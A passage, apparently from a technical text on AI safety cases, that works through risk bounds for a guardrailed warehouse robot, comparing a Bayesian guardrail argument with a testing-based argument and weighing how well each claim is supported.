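| 5. Stopping is safe whenever the guardrail blocks a move | Worst-case braking distance, brake tests | 1% | Theorem about an explicit set, and measurement |

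If all five claims hold, each permitted move has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, so 1,000 moves carry a total risk of at most 1%. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 17.1%, the sum of their separate chances of being false, whether or not the claims are independent. The case therefore supports an upper limit of 18.1% on the overall risk.

Almost none of the 18.1% total comes from the theorem, so a sharper proof would barely reduce it. Cutting δ from 0.001 to one in a billion would lower the total only to 18.0%, whereas halving the doubt about the network would lower it by five percentage points.

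The table includes no claim that the new building will resemble the old one, because the true theory covers both buildings and the credible-set bound doesn't need them to be similar. This makes claims 2 and 4 harder to establish. Claim 2 must hold for a theory that describes every building the robot will enter, and claim 4 requires the network to be accurate on unfamiliar moves and on whatever the planner finds.

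They could also rely on testing. After 30,000 supervised moves without a strike, the limit of one strike in 10,000 moves gives a risk of at most 10% over 1,000 moves. Adding 5% for a misleading record, 5% for the possibility that deployment differs from the tests, and 2% for claims 1 and 5 brings the total to about 22%. This sum is a simplification, because the 5% for a misleading record is the error rate of the test procedure, not the probability that this particular record is misleading. For a short deployment the two arguments are about equally strong, but the evidence from testing is much easier to audit.

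The two arguments give different results for a million moves. The test record allows for up to 100 strikes, while the Bayesian total stays at about 18% if the engineers lower the threshold a thousandfold, to one in 200 million. The guardrail might then block nearly everything, and the network would have to be accurate about far smaller probabilities. Keeping the total constant over more moves is the strongest practical reason for wanting the Bayesian argument to work, but it depends on the two claims with the weakest evidence.

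Restricting the domain would help with both. If a list of a few thousand theories could cover every relevant way the warehouse might behave, the engineers could compute the posterior exactly and drop the network, which would remove most of the doubt in claim 4. Claim 2 would still be a judgement, but an auditor could read the list and look for missing theories.

A convergence theorem belongs in the part of the file that explains why the engineers chose this design, because it gives them a reason to expect that more data and computation would improve the system. They can also train networks of several sizes and check, on problems small enough to solve exactly, whether the error falls as the theorem leads them to expect. The measured errors would be evidence for claim 4, but extrapolating the trend to the full system would be a judgement.

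The convergence theorem cannot go in the table as evidence about the trained system. It applies equally to a network trained for an hour and one trained for a year, even though claim 4 could be true of one and false of the other. Theorem 5.26, the bound on dangerous predictors, could support claim 4 against coordinated errors if someone could quantify its two factors.
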